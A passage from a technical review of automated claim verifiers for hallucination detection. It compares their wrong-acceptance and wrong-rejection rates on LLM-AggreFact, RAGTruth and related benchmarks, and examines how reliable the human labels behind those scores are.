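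Part of the rise since 2024 also comes from a change in the datasets. GPT-4's 75.3 is an average over ten datasets, while the 2026 averages also include RAGTruth, on which the leading systems score between 87 and 91. On the original ten, nimble-v4-max, the best single model of 2026, averages 78.4, about three points more than GPT-4 did in 2024. Guessing gives 50, so GPT-4 was roughly half of the way from guessing to perfect agreement, and nimble-v4-max is 57% of the way.

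The labels are public, and Hobbs and Hinson acknowledge that models may have seen them in training. If so, the recent scores are too high and the real improvement is even smaller.

### Easy and hard datasets

The overall average combines datasets on which verifiers mostly agree with people and others on which they do only a little better than guessing.

| Dataset | AlignScore | MiniCheck-FT5 | GPT-4 (2024) | nimble-v4-max (2026) |
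|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExpertQA | 58.3 | 59.0 | 59.2 | 60.4 |
| AggreFact-CNN | 52.4 | 69.9 | 66.7 | 67.6 |
| TofuEval-MediaSum | 69.2 | 73.6 | 71.4 | 73.3 |
| ClaimVerify | 69.6 | 74.6 | 67.6 | 75.9 |
| AggreFact-XSum | 71.4 | 74.3 | 76.5 | 78.6 |
| FactCheck-GPT | 74.3 | 74.7 | 79.9 | 80.2 |
| TofuEval-MeetingBank | 72.6 | 77.3 | 79.9 | 82.4 |
| WiCE | 66.0 | 72.2 | 80.4 | 87.1 |
| REVEAL | 85.3 | 86.2 | 87.8 | 89.0 |
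| LFQA | 84.5 | 85.2 | 83.1 | 89.0 |
| Average of the ten | 70.4 | 74.7 | 75.3 | 78.4 |

Two thirds of nimble-v4-max's gain over GPT-4 comes from WiCE, ClaimVerify and LFQA. GPT-4 had scored below AlignScore on the last two. On AggreFact-CNN, MediaSum and ClaimVerify, nimble-v4-max still scores below the best result from the 2024 tests. That comparison somewhat favors the 2024 systems, because picking the best of 18 on each dataset partly rewards luck, but the results hardly suggest steady progress.

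Scores on ExpertQA have barely improved. AlignScore, a model released in 2023 with 355 million parameters, scored 58.3, about two points behind models with 27 billion parameters. The six leading published systems of November 2026 score between 59.0 and 60.6.

REVEAL is easier partly because its texts are short, with sources averaging 103 words and claims averaging 11. Source length doesn't explain the other results. WiCE's sources average 1,683 words, over three times as many as ExpertQA's 506, and nimble-v4-max scores 87.1 on WiCE. AggreFact-CNN may be difficult because its claims average 58 words over several sentences, so a verifier has to detect one wrong detail in a mostly accurate passage. For ExpertQA, errors in the human labels are a plausible cause, since a better verifier can't score much higher if many labels are wrong or debatable.

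### General models since GPT-4

Bai, Si and colleagues (2026), in *InFi-Check*, measured the macro-F1 of newer general models on six of LLM-AggreFact's datasets: ClaimVerify, ExpertQA, FactCheck-GPT, REVEAL and the two parts of TofuEval. They used versions that another group had filtered and reprocessed because of noisy labels and ambiguous claims.

| Verifier | Average macro-F1 | ExpertQA | REVEAL |
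|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.9 | 75.9 | 93.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 84.8 | 80.3 | 93.2 |
| o3 | 84.8 | 79.6 | 92.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83.7 | 74.4 | 88.0 |
| InFi-Checker-Qwen | 83.7 | 75.7 | 90.0 |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | 81.4 | 72.9 | 91.0 |
| AlignScore | 80.5 | 75.0 | 92.2 |
| GPT-4o | 78.0 | 68.3 | 86.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 72.5 | 55.6 | 83.2 |

GPT-5 beats AlignScore by 5.4 points here, a modest lead for a far larger and newer model, and the two are less than a point apart on ExpertQA. GPT-4o scores lower than AlignScore. Training again greatly improved a small model, raising Qwen3-8B's average from 72.5 to 83.7. The trained version, InFi-Checker-Qwen, learned from 15,660 synthetic examples to quote evidence, name the type of error and correct it.

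All these models date from 2025 or earlier. The best evidence on a current frontier model is Hobbs and Hinson's test of a general-purpose model that they do not name. They ran it once on 272 claims from each of the 11 LLM-AggreFact datasets, and it averaged 79.63. GauntletScore averaged 80.00 on the same claims, a difference well within chance. Hobbs and Hinson also cite *Jev-as-a-Judge* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026), which found a decision model and a frontier model statistically tied on 495 claims from the benchmark. Both comparisons are small, and a better prompt might help the general models, but neither comparison suggests that stronger general ability has raised agreement with the LLM-AggreFact labels much above 80.

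### Comparing scores across benchmarks

The 81.5 from *TRUE*, the 77.7 from AttributionBench and the 79.5 from LLM-AggreFact do not measure the same thing. One reason is that the benchmarks use different measures and, unlike AUC, balanced accuracy depends on the threshold. The simpler version of SummaC had an AUC of 81.4 in *TRUE* but a balanced accuracy of 67.9 on the original LLM-AggreFact. Its more elaborate version scored 62.1 with the standard threshold and 71.3 after Tang and colleagues tuned the threshold for each dataset, so much of its apparent weakness came from the standard threshold.

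Test conditions also differ between the benchmarks. The highest scores on AttributionBench come from models trained on its own data, whereas LLM-AggreFact's rules don't allow training on its data. *TRUE* includes claims that people wrote for testing, while LLM-AggreFact excludes errors inserted on purpose.

The same verifier can score differently on the same dataset in two collections. The T5 verifier from *TRUE* has a macro-F1 of 80.4 on the LFQA claims in AttributionBench, but a balanced accuracy of 61.8 on those in LLM-AggreFact. The difference in measures doesn't explain this gap, because AttributionBench is evenly balanced and its published error counts give a balanced accuracy of 80.9. The remaining possible explanations are the choice of claims (168 in AttributionBench and 1,911 in LLM-AggreFact) and the preparation of the sources, which Tang and colleagues cut into chunks of 350 tokens.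 But on ExpertQA, the verifier has a balanced accuracy of about 55 in both collections.

Filtering the datasets also changes the scores. On the six datasets that Bai and colleagues used, AlignScore averages a balanced accuracy of 71.6 in the original LLM-AggreFact tests and a macro-F1 of 80.5 on the filtered versions. On ExpertQA, its score rises from 58.3 to 75.0. AlignScore is the same model in both tests, but part of the difference comes from the change of measure.

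## Wrong acceptances and wrong rejections behind the averages

Balanced accuracy combines two error rates, which are far from equal for most verifiers. Godbole and Jia calculated both rates for several verifiers on LLM-AggreFact's development set, which contains different claims from the test set used for the public ranking. They treated the four parts of RAGTruth as separate datasets, so their averages cover 14 datasets instead of 11.

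| Verifier | Mean wrong acceptance rate | Range over datasets | Mean wrong rejection rate | Range over datasets | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 34.1% | 14.5–71.2% | 12.1% | 2.2–31.5% | 76.9 |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | 30.6% | 9.3–69.5% | 16.0% | 5.5–46.8% | 76.7 |
| MiniCheck-RBTA | 24.4% | 8.8–66.1% | 29.0% | 9.9–65.1% | 73.3 |
| MiniCheck-FT5 | 30.6% | 9.1–59.3% | 23.8% | 8.9–50.5% | 72.8 |
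| GPT-3.5-turbo | 34.7% | 11.8–59.3% | 21.0% | 7.1–39.1% | 72.2 |
| AlignScore | 37.3% | 10.2–93.2% | 21.6% | 1.5–53.5% | 70.5 |

Five of the six verifiers accepted unsupported claims more often than they rejected supported ones. GPT-4-turbo had the highest balanced accuracy, but it accepted about a third of the unsupported claims while rejecting only one in eight of the supported ones. MiniCheck-RBTA was the exception, with the lowest wrong acceptance rate and the highest wrong rejection rate. A user who cared only about catching unsupported claims would have done best with it, even though its balanced accuracy was 3.6 points below GPT-4-turbo's.

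The rates vary so much between datasets that the means are a poor guide to the rates on a new one. All six verifiers had their highest wrong acceptance rates on AggreFact-CNN, between 59% and 93%. On FactCheck-GPT, none accepted more than 15% of the unsupported claims. The format of the claims probably explains much of the difference, since the claims are whole summaries in AggreFact-CNN and single facts in FactCheck-GPT. AlignScore accepted nearly everything on AggreFact-CNN, so its wrong rejection rate there was only 1.5% and its balanced accuracy was 52.6, close to the 50 expected from guessing.

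### Equal scores from opposite errors

On ExpertQA, GPT-4-turbo and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B had similar balanced accuracies, 60.8 and 60.0, but tended to err in opposite directions. GPT-4-turbo wrongly accepted 46.9% of unsupported claims and wrongly rejected 31.5% of supported ones, while Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B wrongly accepted 33.2% and wrongly rejected 46.8%.

About one in five ExpertQA claims is unsupported, so a batch of 1,000 would contain about 200 unsupported claims. At their measured error rates, GPT-4-turbo would flag about 360 of the 1,000 claims as unsupported, and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B would flag about 510. At least 70% of the claims each verifier flagged would be supported.

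Two studies from October 2026 found similar contrasts between newer models. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested verifiers on 2,675 complete RAGTruth responses, 35% of which contained something the source contradicted or did not support. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) compared Jev with GPT-6 Astra, a frontier language model, on 495 claims from LLM-AggreFact's development set, 45 from each dataset.

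| Material | Verifier | Wrong acceptance rate | Wrong rejection rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth responses | Perplexity Decider | 31.5% | 3.2% | 82.7 |
| RAGTruth responses | Jev | 20.6% | 14.4% | 82.5 |
| RAGTruth responses | GPT-6 Sol | 5.9% | 28.8% | 82.7 |
| 495 LLM-AggreFact claims | Jev | 23.2% | 18.2% | 79.3 |
| 495 LLM-AggreFact claims | GPT-6 Astra | 14.1% | 26.6% | 79.6 |

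(The last two rows pool all the claims. Averaged over the 11 datasets, as in the public ranking, the balanced accuracies are 73.3 and 73.8.)

On the RAGTruth responses, Decider and GPT-6 Sol have the same balanced accuracy, but one accepts five times as many bad responses as the other. On the 495 claims, the wrong acceptance rates of Jev and Astra differ by 9.1 points, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 13.6, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Do Rosario and Atef gave both verifiers the same criteria for support, so the instructions are unlikely to explain it either. A higher reasoning setting lowered Astra's wrong acceptance rate only slightly, to 13.1%, although the prompt still required a one-word answer.

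In both studies, the general language model was stricter than the decision models in the table. This may not be typical of general language models, since GPT-4-turbo was more lenient on average than any of the MiniCheck models.

### Which claims get flagged

Verifiers with similar scores can also flag different claims. Godbole and Jia compared the claims that GPT-4-turbo and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B flagged as unsupported. Of the claims flagged by at least one verifier, both flagged fewer than 50% on 5 of the 14 datasets and fewer than 65% on 9. If two verifiers each flag 100 claims and 67 of these are the same, the overlap is about 50%.

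The sets of claims flagged by different verifiers overlapped less on datasets where less than a quarter of the claims are unsupported. This is probably because wrong rejections make up much of the flagged set when real errors are rare, and two verifiers may wrongly reject different claims. A developer who studies a system's mistakes by reading only the claims that one verifier flags may therefore get a skewed picture.

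### Error rates and rankings of whole systems

Researchers often use a verifier to estimate how many of a system's claims are unsupported, and individual errors matter less for this purpose if they cancel. Let p be the true share of unsupported claims, a the wrong acceptance rate and r the wrong rejection rate. The verifier then flags a share

q = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)r

This equals p only if the unsupported claims it misses, pa, are as numerous as the supported claims it wrongly flags, (1 − p)r.

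On TofuEval-MediaSum, which contains summaries of broadcast interviews, people marked between 18.6% and 20.4% of the claims from each of six summarizing systems as unsupported. GPT-4-turbo flagged between 6.3% and 12.7%, and MiniCheck-RBTA between 29.7% and 35.6%. Their balanced accuracies on this dataset were nearly the same, at 68.5 and 68.8, so these scores don't show that GPT-4-turbo reported far too few errors and MiniCheck-RBTA far too many.

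The gaps are wider for whole summaries, which count as supported only if every claim in them is supported. For one of the six systems, people found at least one unsupported claim in 49.0% of the summaries, while GPT-4-turbo flagged 19.2% and MiniCheck-RBTA flagged 78.8%.

Whether a verifier reports too few or too many errors depends on the material, so users can't apply the same correction everywhere. GPT-4-turbo reported too few errors in interview summaries, but in the question-answering part of RAGTruth it flagged 21.0% of the claims from Llama-2-70B as unsupported, nearly six times the 3.6% that people marked.

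Verifier errors can also distort comparisons between systems, which a constant bias would not do. Godbole and Jia tested whether pairs of systems had significantly different error rates, first using the human labels and then using the verifier's verdicts. On average over eight datasets, GPT-4-turbo's verdicts led to a different conclusion from the human labels for 26% of pairs, and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B's did for 20%. On TofuEval-MediaSum, the human labels showed no significant difference within any of the 15 pairs, but GPT-4-turbo's verdicts showed one in five of them.

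These errors were mostly about whether two systems differed at all. Neither verifier ever made a significantly worse system look significantly better. The test was also small, with at most six systems per dataset and often too few claims to tell similar systems apart. It still undermines the common finding that a new method lowers the rate of unsupported claims by a few points, when the only evidence is a verifier's count.

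### GauntletScore and its component models

The most detailed figures on recent verifiers come from the November 2026 study of GauntletScore by Hobbs and Hinson, who founded the company that sells it. They chose the system's rules and thresholds on the development set, then froze the system. Before testing began, they committed to a plan for when to stop. The system processed all 29,320 test claims once, in random order, and nobody looked at results for individual claims until the final score was fixed.

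GauntletScore stores each of its two decision models' output for the claim as a whole. The study could therefore score each model separately on the same claims, counting a probability of 0.5 or more as "supported". Hobbs and Hinson do not name the models, which are called A and B here.

| Dataset | Wrong acceptance: GauntletScore | Model A | Model B | Wrong rejection: GauntletScore | Model A | Model B |
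|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 42.1% | 63.2% | 66.7% | 5.0% | 2.6% | 1.8% |
| TofuEval-MediaSum | 41.9% | 52.9% | 57.0% | 8.7% | 2.3% | 3.1% |
| ExpertQA | 40.5% | 48.7% | 42.7% | 39.5% | 29.9% | 36.8% |
| ClaimVerify | 30.8% | 44.8% | 41.8% | 14.2% | 8.1% | 9.4% |
| TofuEval-MeetingBank | 27.3% | 35.3% | 39.3% | 11.9% | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| AggreFact-XSum | 15.0% | 24.9% | 37.7% | 35.1% | 23.5% | 15.1% |
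| REVEAL | 14.7% | 19.2% | 16.2% | 4.0% | 4.8% | 2.2% |
| LFQA | 11.3% | 24.8% | 19.1% | 10.1% | 5.4% | 6.6% |
| FactCheck-GPT | 11.1% | 16.1% | 10.8% | 27.1% | 21.3% | 28.7% |
| RAGTruth | 9.2% | 21.1% | 16.7% | 15.1% | 7.3% | 7.5% |
| WiCE | 7.3% | 16.6% | 23.1% | 28.8% | 11.7% | 13.5% |
| Mean | 22.8% | 33.4% | 33.7% | 18.1% | 10.9% | 11.6% |

Used alone, each of the two decision models wrongly accepts about 33% of unsupported claims and wrongly rejects about 11% of supported ones. GPT-4-turbo had similar rates in Godbole and Jia's tests, at 34.1% and 12.1%. The two studies used different claims, so the comparison is loose, but the decision models are newer and have a different design, and they still accept a similar share of unsupported claims.

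GauntletScore is stricter than model A. It rejects more unsupported claims on all 11 datasets and accepts fewer supported ones on every dataset except REVEAL. This is partly because, for the benchmark, a claim counted as supported only if it received the system's top grade, "Confirmed". GauntletScore also requires every part of a claim to hold.

The extra strictness helped most on AggreFact-CNN, where GauntletScore caught 33 of the 57 unsupported summaries and model A caught 21. GauntletScore was right on 15 summaries that model A got wrong, and eight of these depended on checking the summary one sentence at a time. On WiCE the strictness did harm. GauntletScore rejected 29% of the supported claims, against 12% for model A. In a sample of its WiCE errors, many of the rejections were of fair paraphrases or of claims with a trivial detail missing. (AI agents sorted these samples, and no person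 checked their work.)

A verifier with higher balanced accuracy can be harder to use. On RAGTruth, GauntletScore's balanced accuracy is two points higher than model A's. But 15,102 of the 16,371 claims are supported, so even a modest rise in the wrong rejection rate adds many wrong rejections. The rates in the table imply that GauntletScore caught about 150 more unsupported claims than model A but wrongly rejected nearly 1,200 more supported ones. Only about a third of its rejections were correct, compared with almost half of model A's.

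A rule that compares the numbers in a claim with those in the source had a similar problem, rejecting 107 supported claims while catching 29 unsupported ones. Agreement between the two decision models was a much better signal. The verdict was right for 98.7% of the 5,911 claims that both models classified as supported with high confidence.

The frontier language model that GauntletScore consults for the remaining claims was the strictest verifier of all when used alone. In the smaller test, with 272 claims per dataset, it accepted 79.7% of the supported claims and rejected 79.5% of the unsupported ones. GauntletScore accepted 82.5% of the same supported claims and rejected 77.5% of the unsupported ones, and both differences were larger than chance would explain. Hobbs and Hinson attribute them to GauntletScore's rule that evidence against a claim counts only if two models agree, which makes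 it less likely to reject a claim than the frontier model alone. They present this as an advantage because false alarms waste reviewers' time. On these figures, the frontier model alone would be the better choice where missing an unsupported claim is worse than raising a false alarm.

### Moving the threshold

If a verifier returns a score, its user can partly control the balance between wrong acceptances and wrong rejections by choosing the threshold. Godbole and Jia tested whether a better threshold could correct Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B's estimates of how often six systems in RAGTruth made unsupported claims. They set the threshold using human labels for one system, applied it to the other five, and repeated this with each system in turn. The table gives the average gap, in percentage points, between the share of claims that people marked as unsupported and the verifier-based estimate.

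| Part of RAGTruth | No correction | Threshold set to match the human rate | Threshold set for best balanced accuracy | Corrected counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries (CNN/DM) | 3.9 | 1.9 | 14.8 | 15.3 |
| Recent news | 3.0 | 2.3 | 10.2 | 10.5 |
| Answers to questions (MARCO) | 14.4 | 3.4 | 20.2 | 7.2 |
| Text written from data (Yelp) | 15.4 | 6.0 | 19.3 | 26.9 |

Setting the threshold to match the human rate improved the estimates on all four parts, while setting it for the best balanced accuracy made them worse on all four. Balanced accuracy gives the few unsupported claims in RAGTruth as much total weight as the many supported ones, so it can favor a threshold that catches a few more unsupported claims but wrongly rejects many supported ones. A matched threshold works because wrong acceptances and wrong rejections roughly cancel, so the individual verdicts may be no more accurate.

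Another option is to leave uncertain claims undecided. When Do Rosario and Atef kept only the verdicts in which Jev was most confident, its wrong acceptance rate fell from 23.2% to 2.1%, but it judged only 35% of the claims. At a looser setting, it judged 56%, with a wrong acceptance rate of 10.7%. They measured these rates on the same 495 claims they used to explore the settings, so the rates may be worse on new material.

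### Correcting the counts

Some verifiers return only a label, which leaves no threshold to move. If their error rates are known, the equation for q can be solved for the true share of unsupported claims:

p = (q − r)/(1 − a − r)

The formula's denominator is the verifier's discrimination, J. The example verifier had a 30% wrong acceptance rate and a 10% wrong rejection rate, and it flagged 22% of 1,000 claims. The formula gives (0.22 − 0.10)/0.60 = 0.20, which is the share that people had marked. Results below 0 are set to 0, and results above 1 are set to 1.

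The formula assumes that the verifier has the same error rates on every system's output, which can be badly wrong, as on TofuEval-MediaSum. Across all six systems, GPT-4-turbo's wrong acceptance rate was 59.3% and its wrong rejection rate was 3.7%, so J was only 0.37. For a system with 11.7% of its claims flagged, the formula gives an error rate of 21.6%, close to the human figure of 19.7%. For another with 6.3% flagged, it gives 7.0%, although people had marked 19.2%. GPT-4-turbo must have missed far more of that system's errors than its average rate implies.

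Poor estimates of a and r cause even larger errors. In the news summaries of RAGTruth, people marked only 0.8% of the claims from GPT-3.5-turbo as unsupported. When Godbole and Jia estimated the error rates from that system and used them to correct the counts for the other five, the average gap rose from 4.5 points to 65.6. So few unsupported claims give almost no information about a. If the estimate of a is too high, the denominator shrinks towards zero and the result becomes far too large. For example, with a at 90%, r at 2% and 16% of claims flagged, the formula gives 175%, which is capped at 100%. Estimating the rates from Llama-2-13B, with 9.6% of its claims unsupported, cut the average gap from 3.5 points to 1.8. Godbole and Jia advise against calibrating on the system with the fewest errors.

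### Panels

Adjusting thresholds and correcting counts do not change a verifier's underlying ability. Combining several verifiers could improve accuracy if they make different mistakes. RAIM, a method that Onofri and Di Pietro published in September 2026, combines ten open models of 4 to 9 billion parameters. It uses logistic regression to weight each model's output and tests in advance whether the panel is likely to beat its best member. According to Hobbs and Hinson, RAIM scored about 2.9 points of balanced accuracy below a frontier model on eight benchmarks, at about 1/64 of the price. That may be a good bargain for large volumes of text.

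Shared errors limit how accurate any panel of models can be. Jev and GPT-6 Astra were both wrong on 66 of the 495 claims, about three times as many as if their errors had been independent. Choosing between their verdicts cannot correct those errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found an even stronger pattern in a related task, grading answers against written criteria. In at least five of seven comparisons, even the two models that agreed least with each other agreed more than the best model did with the human labels. When models agree with each other more than with people, a unanimous verdict is weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent.

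### Escalation to a larger model

A cheaper arrangement sends only the doubtful claims to an expensive model. Do Rosario and Atef, who work for a company whose product includes claim verification, simulated this with their stored verdicts. Jev judged every claim, and Astra's verdict replaced Jev's whenever Jev's confidence fell below a threshold. They chose the threshold using some of the claims and tested it on others, repeating this 200 times.

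| Arrangement | Balanced accuracy | Wrong acceptance rate | Cost per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev alone | 73.3 | 23.2% | $0.05 |
| Jev, with about 30% of claims sent to Astra | 74.1 | 19.2% | $2.92 |
| Astra alone | 73.8 | 14.1% | $8.93 |

The combination costs a third as much as Astra, and the differences in balanced accuracy are too small to be meaningful. But it accepts more unsupported claims than Astra because it keeps Jev's verdict on about 70% of them. It costs 61 times as much as Jev alone and reduces wrong acceptances by four points, a drop that is only marginally significant.

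Using Jev's confidence to choose which claims to send to Astra also helped less than the design suggests. Balanced accuracy was 74.0 with the confidence rule and 73.4 when a similar share of claims was sent at random. The confidence rule scored higher at all six shares tested, but 495 claims are too few to confirm the advantage. Jev's probabilities separate supported from unsupported claims fairly well (AUC 0.87), but they are worse at separating its right verdicts from its wrong ones (AUC 0.72), which is what escalation depends on. If Jev's wrong verdicts could be identified perfectly, sending only those claims to Astra would raise balanced accuracy to 82.9.

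Liu and colleagues had more success with decision models alone. They sent the most accurate model's least confident cases to the next model, and could send that model's least confident cases to a third. This beat the best single model by 1.9 to 3.3 points on three of the five kinds of hallucination they studied. Those gains are optimistic because they chose the share of cases to send on using the same items they used for scoring.

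## How reliable the human labels are

The error rates in the previous sections were calculated as if every human label were correct. If a label is wrong, a verifier's correct judgment counts as an error, and a judgment that repeats the annotator's mistake counts as correct. Several groups have rechecked benchmark labels to find out how often they are wrong, usually looking only at claims where a language model disagreed with the label.

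### A recheck of 14 benchmarks

Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, sampled claims from the 11 datasets of LLM-AggreFact and from SciFact, Hover and CoverBench. A language model first discarded about 42% of the claims because nobody could check them as written, such as "Employees have 52 days to accept." Another 3% were dropped because they nearly copied the source. After balancing the two labels, the researchers had 1,749 claims. Reading them all would have taken too long, so they narrowed the set in three steps.

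1. Four models (o3-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B) gave a verdict and their reasoning for every claim. At least one of them contradicted the human label on about 40% of the claims.
2. Three automatic judges, all running on GPT-4o-mini, examined the reasoning behind those verdicts. One judged whether it covered every part of the claim, one whether it led logically to the verdict, and one whether each step was sound. Only claims with reasoning that satisfied all three judges stayed in, which left 344.
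3. Two of the paper's authors read each remaining claim, its source and the model's reasoning. They decided whether the reasoning was correct and noted anything debatable.

When neither reader found anything debatable, a claim counted as mislabeled if both accepted the model's reasoning and as a model error if both rejected it. All other claims counted as ambiguous. The readers' first answers matched on only 52.4% of the claims, so the group went over many of the mismatches again to correct careless mistakes. The final count was 117 mislabeled claims, 159 ambiguous ones and 68 model errors, so the model was clearly wrong in only about a fifth of these disagreements.

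Most of the corrections changed "unsupported" labels to "supported". The sample began with 876 supported and 873 unsupported claims. After the group corrected wrong labels and removed ambiguous claims, the sample had 897 supported and 693 unsupported. The original annotators may have been too strict, but the procedure also favored this result. The four models' instructions required only that a source "strongly" imply a claim, and models with a lenient standard will mostly dispute "unsupported" labels. The readers also saw the model's argument before deciding, which may have swayed them.

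### Kinds of ambiguity

Seo and colleagues sorted the 159 ambiguous claims by the main reason for doubt. The remaining 2.5% fitted none of the four kinds below.

| Kind | Share | Source | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual: the source is incomplete or indirect | 37.7% | Describes a fashion photographer called Richardson | Terry Richardson is a famous fashion photographer |
| Linguistic: the wording has more than one reading | 29.6% | A betting company deletes a tweet and says "It was a joke, and no offense was meant" | The company apologizes for the tweet |
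| Knowledge: the reader needs a fact from elsewhere | 20.1% | Lists the phonetic symbol ɲ among a language's consonants | The language has the Spanish ñ |
| Numerical: the answer depends on rounding | 10.1% | Gives an average weight of 197.9 pounds | The average is around 198 pounds |

Some of these examples are more debatable than others. Few readers would reject "around 198 pounds", but people could argue for a long time about whether the company apologized. The usual standard for attribution is whether an ordinary reader would agree. That doesn't settle the ñ example either, because it depends on what an ordinary reader knows. When there are only two labels, annotators have to choose one even in debatable cases.

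### Scores and rankings after cleaning

The cleaned set, ClearFacts, has 1,590 claims. The next table compares macro-F1 on ClearFacts with macro-F1 on the original 1,749 claims and labels. The language models' prompts contained no worked examples. MiniCheck-7B is the same model as Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B in earlier sections.

| Verifier | Original | Cleaned | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
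| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 86.0 | 1 | 1 |
| MiniCheck-7B | 73.4 | 81.2 | 2 | 5 |
| o1 | 72.7 | 85.4 | 3 | 2 |
| R1-Qwen2.5 32B | 70.8 | 82.9 | 4 | 3 |
| R1-Llama 3.3 70B | 69.7 | 81.7 | 5 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 68.9 | 81.2 | 6 | 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.0 | 67.2 | 9 | 9 |

MiniCheck-7B falls from second to fifth, but the verifiers in third to sixth place are within 1.7 points of each other, a gap that chance could explain. On the LLM-AggreFact claims alone, MiniCheck-7B still scores higher than o1 after cleaning, at 86.7 to 85.4. It falls behind o1 overall because of its results on Hover and CoverBench, where claims often combine several facts.

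The way the claims were chosen also accounts for some of the gains. Seo and colleagues left the four models used to select claims out of the ranking, but the language models they did rank used the same instructions. On the ambiguous claims with their original labels, o1 had a macro-F1 of 9.4 and Llama 3.1 8B had 13.5, while guessing would give around 50. The researchers suggest that benchmarks differ in how they label ambiguous cases. A simpler explanation is that a claim entered this group only if a strong model had contradicted its label, so similar models were likely to contradict it too.

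Label errors can substantially lower a model's measured accuracy. Suppose a model had 72.7% accuracy on the original 1,749 claims and contradicted the label on all 276 that were later corrected or removed. Cleaning the labels would make 117 of those verdicts correct and remove the other 159 from the count, which would raise the model's accuracy to 87.3% without any change in the model. o1's score rose to 85.4, close to that maximum. MiniCheck-7B agreed with the original labels more often, so it gained less.

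### Few-shot prompts

Seo and colleagues also gave the language models nine worked examples, three each of supported, unsupported and contradicted claims. Scores on ClearFacts rose for all but one model. GPT-4o went from 83.3 to 87.3, Llama 3.1 8B from 67.2 to 73.9, and o1 from 85.4 to 88.7, the best result in the study. The choice of examples mattered little for GPT-4o, which scored between 86.4 and 87.4 with four other sets.

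The examples may not explain all of the improvement, because the instructions changed too. The few-shot prompt dropped the wording about strong implication and required models to reject a claim if any of its information was missing from the source. The models became stricter. For example, o1 accepted 60.0% of the contextually ambiguous claims, down from 86.7%. Separating the two effects would require an experiment that changed only the examples.

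Newer models have not clearly scored above this level. In *TriQua* (2026), two large Qwen3.5 models with few-shot prompts had F1 scores of 86.2 and 87.6 on ClearFacts.

### Errors that a recheck can miss

Nobody reread the other 1,405 claims. If all four models made the same mistake as the annotator, the claim was not sent for human review, and the wrong label is still in ClearFacts. The same is true if a model spotted the mistake but explained it badly. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that these claims may contain errors, though their preliminary tests suggested that there were few.

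A later study, *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), rechecked RAGTruth and also inspected 70 randomly chosen responses on which its automatic auditor agreed with the original label. More than 98% of these labels were correct, so at most one was wrong. That is reassuring, but one error in 70 is still compatible with a true error rate of more than 7%.

Seo and colleagues also warn against applying their figure of 16% (mislabeled and ambiguous claims together) to the full benchmarks. The reasons they give would shift the figure in different directions. Discarding vague claims at the start and leaving most claims unread probably lowered it. Balancing the labels probably raised it, because "unsupported" labels were overturned most often and are less common in most of the original datasets.

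It is hard to tell how far wrong labels explain verifiers' low scores on ExpertQA, the dataset on which they have barely improved since 2023. Seo and colleagues began with 50 supported and 50 unsupported claims from it and ended with 57 and 29, after removing 14 as ambiguous. They therefore judged at least seven of the "unsupported" labels to be wrong. But o1 with few-shot prompts still scored only 79.4 on the cleaned ExpertQA claims, compared with 90 or more on nine of the other ten LLM-AggreFact datasets. Vague claims might account for more of the difficulty, but the evidence is mixed. In a separate test, the initial filter rejected 63 of 100 ExpertQA claims, but it also rejected 68 of 100 from LFQA, on which verifiers do very well.

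### Label errors in TRUE

Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, rechecked 160 examples from each of four datasets in the TRUE benchmark. They had GPT-4 and PaLM 2 judge every example with four different prompts and averaged the results. Where the average contradicted the label, two of them judged the example again. Unlike the readers in the Seo study, these two saw neither the original label nor the models' verdict.

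| Dataset | Material | Models contradicted the label | Label was wrong | Lower bound for the full dataset | Agreement among the original annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEGIN | Conversational replies | 34.4% | 21.2% | 15.8% | Alpha 0.70 |
| MNBM | News summaries | 39.4% | 16.9% | 11.6% | Kappa 0.70 |
| VitaminC | Fact verification | 17.5% | 8.1% | 4.4% | Kappa 0.71 |
| PAWS | Paraphrases | 22.5% | 6.2% | 3.0% | 94.7% match with the majority |

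(The lower bounds allow for sampling error with 95% confidence.)

Some labels are plainly wrong. For example, one BEGIN source describes Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016, but the reply "She is the nominee in 2016" was labeled "unsupported". Overall, the label was wrong in a little under half of the cases where it differed from a model's prediction, so a disagreement alone is a poor reason to change a label. When the model's confidence was above 95%, the label was wrong in over two thirds of the disagreements.

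The corrected labels raised GPT-4's AUC from 0.81 to 0.93 and moved it from third place to first. GPT-4 had helped choose which labels to recheck, so its score was bound to benefit. But Llama 3's AUC also rose, from 0.75 to 0.86, and it had no part in the selection. A small DeBERTa model's AUC fell from 0.84 to 0.80, and its rank dropped from second to eighth. It had been trained on other examples from the same datasets, and Nahum and colleagues think it had also learned the annotators' errors.

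### Missed errors in summaries and answers

Seo and colleagues mostly found labels that were too strict, but other rechecks found labels that were too lenient. In *LLMs as Factual Reasoners*, Laban, Kryściński and colleagues (2023) examined 101 summaries in AggreFact, the source of two LLM-AggreFact datasets. All were labelled "consistent", but GPT-4 had called them inconsistent. GPT-4's explanation identified a real error in 80 of them, so at least 6% of the benchmark's labels are wrong. The true share could be higher because the group did not recheck any "inconsistent" labels.

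*Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) describes a similar result for another set of summaries. The authors had a language model list as many possible errors as it could, then reviewed each one. Known errors rose from 1,627 to 2,131, and the authors dropped 181 examples they could not decide on.

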